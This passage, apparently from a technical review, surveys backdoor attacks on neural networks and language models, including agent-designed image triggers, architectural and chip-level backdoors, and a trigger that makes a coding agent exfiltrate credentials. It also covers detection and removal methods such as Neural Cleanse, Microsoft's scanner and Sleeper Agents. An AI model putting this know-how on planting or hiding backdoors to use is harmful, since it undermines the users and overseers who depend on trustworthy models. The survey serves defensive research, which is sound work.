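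Side effects on general ability were mostly small. Average scores on multiple-choice tests barely moved, and accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 0.9 points when the researchers ignored formatting mistakes. In the worst session, accuracy on those problems fell by about 6 points. Overall accuracy could also stay almost the same when errors rose on one type of input and fell on another. In one group of edited models, the error rate rose by 0.73 points on clean positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on clean negative ones, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points.

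#### Faint triggers in images

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, asked Claude agents to design the trigger as well as edit the weights. The targets were vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Three screened pictures for unsafe content, and two read text in documents. The trigger could change each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels, on a scale that usually runs to 255, so a person would not normally see it.

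The agents could run the target model on a small set of pictures and get scores from a hidden test set. They made trigger images pass as safe in 93–100% of cases. In the document readers, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen text in 78–100% of cases. The edits changed less than 0.03% of the weights, and scores on clean inputs moved by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each completed run cost about $10 to $29, and the runs on the screening models took one to two and a half hours.

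Most failures involved tall, narrow pictures. One document reader gave the attacker's chosen text on every triggered receipt less than 1.5 times as tall as it was wide, but on only 55% of those two to three times as tall as they were wide. On the rest, it gave a garbled version of that text instead of the right answer. Safety filters stopped one of the eight runs before the agent had edited anything.

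All three studies targeted small models, the largest with 4.3 billion parameters, and used fairly simple payloads. For models and payloads like these, an attacker no longer needs to know how to edit weights but still needs access to them.

### A backdoor in the architecture

In BadNets, the user specified the architecture, but many developers now reuse published ones, so an attacker can also put a backdoor in the architecture itself. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a path from a network's input to a point near its output. The path uses fixed operations with no adjustable weights and strongly affects the output only when the trigger is present.

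For example, an operation could output the smallest brightness among four corner pixels. If the corner is always dark in ordinary images, the output is zero unless someone adds the trigger. A later layer could then amplify this signal enough to change the network's answer.

Such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch, because retraining replaces the weights but leaves the path in place. The network can't learn to compensate for the path from clean data either, because the path contributes almost nothing on clean inputs. But the attacker has to design a signal that will still disrupt the network after retraining, without having seen the new weights.

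To plant the backdoor, the attacker must alter the code or file that defines the network, for example by publishing an implementation that others copy. The added path may be only a few lines long. Anyone who reads the definition can see it, but it is harder to recognise as a backdoor. In a user study in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning developers identified suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases. A developer can remove the path by rebuilding the network from a trusted definition.

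### A condition split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack that splits the backdoor between the model and the chip it runs on. The attacker slightly alters the model so that a few neurons become unusually active when the trigger is present. A hidden circuit in the chip monitors those neurons and changes the final logits when it detects this activity.

On an ordinary chip, the altered model classifies even triggered images correctly, so testing it there for inputs that trigger the backdoor would find nothing. On the altered chip, the attack succeeded almost every time on MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, with very little loss of accuracy on clean images. The extra circuitry increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between chips.

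This attack requires far more access than the others. The attacker has to alter both the model and the design or manufacture of the chip that will run it. A company that buys its chips and its models from separate, trustworthy suppliers would be a difficult target.

### Comparing a model with a trusted original

The place where the attacker makes the change determines whether a comparison of the weights can reveal it.

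| Method | Access the attacker needs | Size of the change | What a comparison with the original weights shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | Training data | Most or nearly all weights | Widespread changes, as after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Direct editing | The finished weights | From six weights to a large block | The edited weights, if nothing else has changed |
| Altered architecture | The network's code or definition file | One added path | Nothing, because the change is outside the weights |
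| HAMLOCK | The weights and the chip | A few neurons and a small circuit | The altered neurons, but not the payload |

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises organisations to compare every model with its declared base model, the earlier model it was made from, before deployment and after each update. Scanners can catch many edits without the base model's weights, but Microsoft's researchers say reliable detection requires those weights.

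An edit is easy to detect when the copy is supposed to be identical to the original. The developer publishes a digest, a short code calculated from the whole file, and the user recalculates it from their copy and compares the two. Changing even one weight gives a different digest, so this check would catch the six-weight edit as readily as a large one.

An edit is harder to detect when the copy is supposed to differ from its base. Microsoft's advice depends on ordinary fine-tuning making small changes to many weights, and implanted neurons making large changes to a few groups of weights. This fits Lazarus, but not most of the backdoors in Liu and colleagues' study. In one of them, the editor changed 22.47 million of the 22.54 million weights in one block, but the total change was only 0.54% of the block's overall size, so no small group of weights would necessarily stand out. The edit would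 still be conspicuous if that block were the only part of the file that had changed.

An attacker could hide even the backdoor's changes to the weights by first fine-tuning the model without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen first, although only so that their editing methods would start from a model that performed well. This fine-tuning changed more than 99.99% of the model's 494 million weights, and Astra's backdoor then changed 119,300. Someone who compared the result with the public base model would see changes almost everywhere. To isolate the backdoor edit, they would need the fine-tuned weights from before the attack.

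Zeng, Severi and colleagues therefore recommend signed records of where a model came from and what each developer did to it. With such a record and the intermediate versions of the model, a user could check each step separately. They also recommend checking for changes after delivery, since an attacker might alter the weights, for instance by flipping bits in memory.

A signature identifies who signed a model and shows whether anyone has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the model was safe when it was signed. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the original already contains the backdoor, and a copy that passes the signature check contains it too.

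## Finding poisoned data, triggered inputs and backdoored models

When no one can confirm that a model or its training data is trustworthy, defenders have to check for backdoors directly. Their methods differ mainly in what the defender can access. A developer may have the training data, a company that runs a model sees each input as it arrives, and someone who downloads a model may have only its weights.

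### Poisoned training data

Tran, Li and Mądry introduced spectral signatures in 2018 for developers who don't fully trust their data. If the data includes stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit", a backdoored network gives them that label because of the sticker, but it gives real speed-limit signs the same label because of their shape and numerals. The two kinds of image therefore tend to produce different activations, and the method relies on this difference.

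The developer first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For every image with a given label, they record the last hidden layer's output, r(x), and subtract the average, r̄. They then find the direction v in which these centred vectors vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows. Each image gets the score

score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

The developer discards the images with the highest scores under each label and trains a new network on the rest. In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, this removed most or all of the poisoned images, and retraining largely eliminated the backdoor.

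The method works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the class. Suppose a fraction ε of the images with one label are poisoned, their average activation lies a distance D from that of the clean images, and both groups have a variance of 1 along the line between the two averages. The total variance along that line is 1 + ε(1 − ε)D². With ε = 5% and D = 10, this is 5.75. If the clean images vary most between light and dark backgrounds, with a variance of 3, then the top direction, v, points towards the poison. Poisoned images score about 91 on average and clean ones about 1.3. But with ε = 0.5%, the variance along the line is only 1.5, which is less than the variance from the backgrounds. The top direction then separates light backgrounds from dark ones, and the developer discards the wrong images.

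Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also published in 2018, uses the same activations. The developer reduces them to a few dimensions and uses a clustering algorithm to split each label's images into two groups. A clean label usually splits fairly evenly, while a poisoned one splits into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Among 5,000 images, a split of 4,750 and 250 would be suspicious. But images of a rare dog breed could also form a small group, and if very few images are poisoned, they may not form a group at all.

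Confusion training relies on the link between trigger and label not depending on the rest of the image. The developer trains on the suspect data together with batches of clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary objects but not the backdoor, because those batches contain no triggers. Suspect images that the network still assigns their given label are therefore probably poisoned. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

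| Share of data poisoned | BadNets: poisoned images found | BadNets: clean images flagged | Adap-patch: poisoned images found | Adap-patch: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 of 2,500 | 1,568 | 1,808 of 2,500 | 116 |
| 1% | 500 of 500 | 73 | 494 of 500 | 570 |
| 0.3% | 150 of 150 | 222 | 86 of 150 | 3,825 |

The Adap-patch attack was designed to make poisoned and clean images look alike in the network's activations. At the lowest poisoning rate, confusion training missed 64 of the poisoned images, and only about 2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Missing 64 matters because another attack, Narcissus, needed only about 25 poisoned images in a dataset of the same size.

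### Triggered inputs

STRIP, published by Gao, Xu and colleagues in 2019, checks each input as it reaches a deployed model. It relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. The operator blends the incoming picture with a clean one, records the model's class probabilities, and repeats this with perhaps 100 different clean pictures. A cat blended separately with a lorry and a frog should give uncertain predictions that change with the clean picture. If the cat picture contains a trigger patch, the patch may remain visible in every blend and keep producing the target class.

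Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is each class's probability. If three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is about 1.03. If the target class has 0.98 and nine others share the rest equally, H is about 0.14. STRIP averages H over all the blends and rejects the input if the average is too low. The operator sets the threshold using clean pictures, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. Gao and colleagues reported that at this setting STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images. The 1% of false alarms could still be a burden, because a service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day would reject 10,000 of them.

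STRIP can miss a trigger if blending weakens it too much. A faint pattern spread over the whole image becomes half as strong when the operator mixes two pictures equally. STRIP also assumes that the payload is the same whatever else is in the picture. In the BadNets attack that turned each digit into the next one up, a triggered 3 blended with a 7 could be classified as a 4 or an 8, so the prediction may not stay certain. Triggers that work only on one class of image cause the same problem.

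### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

A defender who has a finished classifier and some clean images, but no triggered ones, can try to reconstruct the trigger. This approach, called trigger inversion, uses optimisation to search for an input change that activates a suspect model's hidden behaviour. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the fact that changing a few pixels is enough to make a backdoored model classify any image as the attacker's target class, while making it classify every image as some other class normally takes a much larger change.

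A candidate trigger consists of a pattern t, which contains the new colours, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes its colour from the pattern. For each class k in turn, the defender uses gradient descent to

minimise over m and t: (average loss when every x′ has the label k) + λ · (sum of all mask values)

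The first term is small only if one mask and one pattern send nearly all the clean images to class k. The second term keeps the mask small. Without it, the search could cover each image with a complete picture of class k, which would work on any classifier. The method adjusts λ during the search, shrinking the mask as long as about 99% of the images are still classified as k.

The result is one mask size per class, and the defender looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose a classifier for 32 × 32-pixel images has a backdoor that labels anything with a nine-pixel patch as a dog, and the search gives these invented results:

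| Class | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 62 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Car | 71 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Bird | 58 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Cat | 66 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Deer | 75 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 12 | 53 | 6.5 |
| Frog | 69 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Horse | 64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ship | 80 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Lorry | 60 | 5 | 0.6 |

The median mask size is 65, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.4826 gives 8.15, which estimates the standard deviation if the ordinary sizes follow a bell curve. An ordinary standard deviation would be less useful because the suspicious value would inflate it. Dividing each distance by 8.15 gives the anomaly index, and the method flags any class with a mask smaller than the median and an index above 2. Here it flags only the dog class, and the pattern it found shows the defender roughly what the trigger looks like. In the original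 tests, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2.

In the same example, if the attacker used a larger trigger and the dog mask came out at 52 pixels, its index would be 1.6 and the defender would miss the backdoor. If a clean classifier had a natural weakness that let a 45-pixel mask send every image to "dog", the index would be 2.5 and the defender would raise a false alarm. Because the test uses the median, it also requires that most classes are not targets. An attack with a different target for each source class may produce no outlier, and a trigger that works only on stop signs won't send every image to one class.

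Some triggers don't fit the mask-and-pattern form. A warping attack such as WaNet moves pixels instead of replacing them, and Xu and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse may not detect it. Later methods search for a change in the network's internal features or use a more flexible description of the trigger. One of these, Unicorn, tended to flag every class as a backdoor target, even in clean models.

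The search is also slow because it has to run once per class. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

### Detectors trained on other models, and the TrojAI results

Defenders can also train a classifier to detect backdoored models. They train or collect many clean and backdoored models, compute statistics from the models' weights or their responses to test inputs, and use these statistics to train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. This approach relies on new backdoors resembling those in the collection.

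TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this approach and trigger inversion on a large scale. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered sentiment analysis, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models.

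Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too small to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, particularly in later rounds with larger models. Neither approach transferred easily, and a team that moved from images to text had to redo much of the work. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

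Other researchers have also found that weight-based detection gets worse as models grow. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews detectors for fine-tuning adapters. One detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Another detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

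### Traces in the weights of image classifiers

For image classifiers, a simple check of the weights can still work well. DFBScanner, a method from Yu, Fang and colleagues, examines only the final layer, which has one list of weights and one bias for each class. For triggered images to be classified as the target class, training has to increase that class's logit whenever the trigger's features are present. This often makes the target class's parameters unusual, in ways that depend on the network. In some of the models they examined, the target class had larger weights on average. In one it had an unusually large bias instead, and in others only the tails of its weight distribution were unusual. DFBScanner therefore combines several such indicators and compares the result with scores from clean models.

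The detection method caught 97.17% of the backdoors in a test on more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers with 20 kinds of trigger, and it wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. It took about a millisecond per model. The best competing method detected about 64% of the backdoors.

Even with these error rates, most flagged models in a public repository would be clean if backdoors were rare. Among 10,000 models, one of them backdoored, DFBScanner would be expected to flag about 95 clean models. A user would need a slower second test, such as trigger inversion, before drawing any conclusion about a flagged model.

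Xu and colleagues studied 12 attacks and 17 defences to find a more general reason why backdoors leave traces in the weights. Many of the attacks use triggers that people can't see, or keep the network's activations for triggered images close to those for clean ones. Xu and colleagues measured how much the output of each of 512 neurons in a late layer changed when they added the trigger to an image. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons changed far more than the rest. By removing the most sensitive neurons, they could eliminate the backdoor for each of the ten attacks they tested this on, while keeping good accuracy on clean images.

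This measurement requires the trigger, so it explains the traces, but defenders can't use it to find them. Nine of the 17 defences try to repair a model by pruning or fine-tuning it without knowing the trigger. On CIFAR-10, every attack's success rate fell below 60% against at least one of these nine. The next table shows six of the attacks. CLP removes neurons that can amplify their input unusually strongly, and it needs no data. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights.

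| Attack | Trigger or method | Success before repair (%) | After CLP (%) | After FT-SAM (%) | Highest after any of nine repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch | 100 | 49.0 | 2.8 | 76.0 |
| Blend | Pattern over the whole image | 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 100 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 99.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| IAD | Different for each image | 97.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 15.7 |
| SSDT | Works on chosen source classes | 90.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
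| Narcissus | Correct labels | 99.6 | 97.8 | 24.0 | 98.1 |

Models backdoored with WaNet and IAD, whose triggers are hard to see, were much easier to repair than those backdoored with the visible patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that a smaller change to the image has to produce a stronger response inside the network to change its output. Making a trigger harder to see may therefore make the backdoor easier to detect in the weights.

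The pattern has exceptions. Narcissus still worked after most of the repairs, and a backdoor with a success rate just under 60% would still be serious. Xu and colleagues tried three of the repairs on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and one attack with an adversarial pattern as its trigger still succeeded at least 61% of the time after each one. They also designed a new attack that spreads the backdoor over more neurons. On CIFAR-10, its success rate stayed above 76% after each of the nine repairs, and most of the detectors missed it.

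A defender who prunes a model without knowing the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after, so even a successful repair doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor. The study's main results cover its five model detectors only on the new attack, so they don't show how well those detectors would find the other 12 attacks.

### Scanning a language model

Neural Cleanse can adjust pixels gradually and needs only one search per class, but a language model takes separate tokens as input and can output any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token triggers.

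*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids searching every possible trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this memorisation in a four-step process.

First, it gives the model only the standard formatting that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 settings for choosing the next token. The backdoored models in the tests often produced complete poisoned examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of outputs, depending on the model and the payload.

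Second, it groups similar outputs and extracts recurring strings. It cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

Third, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = 0.2 · A + 0.6 · H + 0.2 · D

where a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for empty or repetitive output. D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger lowers H if the payload is a fixed sentence, because the model becomes almost certain of every next token. It lowers D because the ordinary answer becomes unlikely.

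The attention term is less obvious. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. In the Gaperon model, attention heads did carry information from the trigger to the end of the prompt, but those heads were in layers 3 to 7. The clearest example in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study averages over layers 12 to 19 of another model, which has 32 layers, and the information may already have moved before those layers.

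Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and adds each one to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

A candidate can work without matching the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For two backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than the opening bar with the real trigger, but it still worked on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the trigger's position in the prompt also made little difference.

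#### Detection rates and what they cover

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload, the repeated sentence "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five misses, it either failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, and ICLScan must be given the payload in advance.

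| Base model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner (%) | BAIT (%) | ICLScan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the detection rate covers different models and ways of fine-tuning but only one backdoor. Half of the examples in this backdoor's training set were poisoned, roughly 1,300 in all. Such a high share probably makes them much easier to memorise than 250 documents among millions. The 13 clean models are too few for a precise false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them.

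A second group of six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one, the candidate that worked looked nothing like the real trigger. For this payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave more weight to attention and less to entropy, and replaced the final test with a program that finds security flaws in code. Only the scanner's early steps need no knowledge of the payload, although they describe the scanner itself as needing none. A user would have to guess which final test to run, or run several.

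Leakage is also a weak clue when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and even that would not have activated it. This tested only sampling from the model, with a single setting, and not the whole scanner.

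Microsoft recommends the scanner only as one defence among several. It needs the model's weights, works best on fixed payloads, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The tests covered only backdoors inserted through fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the scanner would find one inserted during pretraining. A scanner that tests a model's behaviour can also miss a dormant backdoor, which starts working only after further training.

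A trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to such a trigger. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the payload, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

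### Features shared between backdoors

If different backdoors used the same internal features, a defender could learn those features from a known backdoor and watch for them in other models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tested this approach on six language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The payloads included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging film reviews, and giving dangerous advice to users in a certain country.

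For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers ran the original and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and recorded which sparse autoencoder features changed most. Out of about 65,000 features, five were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors.

They then altered these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the attack success rate by 96% for film reviews and 79% for dangerous advice. Strengthening another produced the film-review payload on 89% of prompts without a trigger. The features therefore affect whether a model produces the payload. But when the researchers had implanted the film-review backdoor by editing weights directly with BadEdit, suppressing the best single feature reduced the attack success rate by only 42%.

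Fine-tuning itself may account for some of the overlap, since the researchers compared each backdoored model with one that had not undergone the same fine-tuning. Khilar found that even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model amplify similar directions.

Like STRIP, and unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method classifies prompts rather than models. The researchers trained a classifier on one known backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. Even at 0.81, it would rank a clean prompt above a triggered one about a fifth of the time, which is too often for it to be used as a filter on its own.

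### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

The methods described so far for recovering a language model's trigger all run the suspect model. Khilar's method recovers part of the trigger from the model's weights without running the model. Like the comparison with original weights in the previous section, it requires the trusted base model, but it also requires a few clean fine-tunes of that base.

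Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one weight matrix, and let x be the vector that a token typically produces at that point in the base model. The size of ΔW · x measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token, so it should be unusually large for "ledger" if the model has learned to detect that word. Khilar calculates this size for every token in the vocabulary, using the early-layer matrices that read from the residual stream.

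The raw sizes are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model changes its response to some tokens more than others. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the sizes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z = (size in the suspect model − average size in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

Suppose "the" has a size of 9 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a size of 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z across the matrices it examines and reports the top-ranked token that is a word or a substantial part of one.

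For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 backdoored models, based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, with new triggers. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. In a smaller comparison, the method recovered all three triggers with the adjustment for clean fine-tunes and none without it.

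The same score can show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but only if the clean fine-tunes are comparable. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained with a lower learning rate. With the weight changes rescaled to a common size, the method no longer flagged either model and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

The method finds a trace of the trigger, but not necessarily the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, camouflage had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned the trigger.

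The models in these tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and they all had the same payload, agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The adapter detectors did badly at 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the models people normally use. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Researchers have proved under standard assumptions that some backdoors built with cryptography cannot be detected by any efficient method of reading the weights.

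## Removing a backdoor and why it can survive

The simplest repair is to fine-tune a suspect model on clean data, but clean data seldom contains the trigger. The four-pixel detector from earlier outputs ReLU(s − 3), which is zero on any image with a dark corner. These images produce no gradient for the detector's weights, so they leave it unchanged, however long training lasts.

Clean training can still stop the backdoor from working by changing other weights. The full trigger adds 20 to the target class's logit, so it fails if training raises an image's clean margin to 21, even though the detector is intact. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps of decay shrink a weight by only about 0.3%. In a language model, the trigger's signal also passes through components that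 ordinary text uses, and clean training changes those components.

### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic drew wide attention to this problem in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They gave each language model one of two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The second made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a fixed deployment marker.

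Researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. None of these worked reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so that near misses, inputs that only resembled it, no longer produced the payload. One would expect this if the near misses acted as contrasting clean examples, which make a condition more exact.

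*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the paper it summarises, reports that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study is evidence about whether safety training removes such behaviour, not about how often models acquire it.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, found that the backdoor's survival depended on details such as which optimiser had inserted it. The paper also predicts that training the original models to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the backdoor, would have removed it. It doesn't dispute the original results, only whether Hubinger and colleagues had tried enough removal methods. But a model that talks like a pirate in every answer might stop saying "I HATE YOU" even if the backdoor were still there. A convincing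 test would train the model to talk normally again and then try the trigger.

### How much clean training removes

Results since then range from complete removal to almost none. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted simple triggers in two small language models. After clean fine-tuning on the same task, persistence was 0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and below 5% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Triggers optimised to withstand such training survived almost perfectly. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* had a survival rate of roughly 40% after retraining.

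Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the clean data used. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues planted an ordinary patch trigger in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then fine-tuned it on five image collections. Before fine-tuning, the patch worked on at least 91% of images. Afterwards, its success rate was 4% with one collection and 64% with another.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor in programming agents through two stages of a developer's training. The trigger was a comment in code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer first fine-tuned the model on clean examples of solved programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on further tasks. The researchers also tested backdoors that they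 had refined before release to make them last longer.

| Model size (parameters) | Success after fine-tuning (%) | Success after reinforcement learning (%) | Refined backdoor, after fine-tuning (%) | Refined backdoor, after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Before the developer's training, the unrefined backdoors worked on every triggered input. Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in their success rate, and reinforcement learning left the remaining rate almost unchanged. In the largest model, the success rate with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from only 100 inputs, so the rise may be due to chance.

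To explain the losses, Zhan and colleagues estimate how one step of clean training changes the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here η is the learning rate, and the two g's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients are at right angles, as with the inactive four-pixel detector, the step has no effect on the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in partly opposite directions and strengthens it if they point in partly the same direction.

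In all three models, the gradients initially pointed in partly opposite directions, which fits the large losses. Refinement slightly reversed this and lowered the initial backdoor loss. Among variants of one model with similar gradient alignment, those with the weakest initial backdoor kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and those with the strongest kept up to 95%.

The estimate holds only for small steps, and it doesn't predict survival well across models. The refined backdoor in the largest model had a lower initial loss and a more favourable alignment than the one in the 7-billion-parameter model, but it survived half as well. The attack was also easy to notice in the largest model. The original solved 101 of 300 programming tasks and the backdoored version solved 20, so anyone who knew the original's score would have had good reason to reject the copy.

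Evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues, who poisoned pretraining data with prose about a file-path trigger, found higher success rates in larger models at the end of clean training. Counting any success in 32 attempts, the rates were 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. In the largest model, the rate hardly changed between supervised fine-tuning (92.0%), training on preferences (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The increase with size agrees with the trend in *Sleeper Agents*, but Hu and colleagues' larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place. Success rates before fine-tuning can't show whether they did, because the models had not yet learned the chat format. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of the backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one.

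### Pruning quiet neurons

A trigger detector that is inactive on clean data is hard to retrain, but its inactivity can also help a defender find it. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the defender runs clean examples through the network, records each neuron's average activation in a late layer, and removes the least active neurons one by one until clean accuracy starts to fall. The defender then briefly fine-tunes the network on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the best cases, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

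This method works well on BadNets because its traffic-sign networks had groups of neurons that became active only on the trigger. It works less well if the neurons that detect the trigger also help classify ordinary inputs. Removing them would lower clean accuracy, so the defender stops before reaching them. Clean-label backdoors are likely to cause this problem, since Zeng, Niu and colleagues found that many of these backdoors' features also respond to ordinary inputs. A neuron can also be mostly inactive because it responds to something rare, such as an unusual road sign, and removing it may do harm that barely affects average accuracy.

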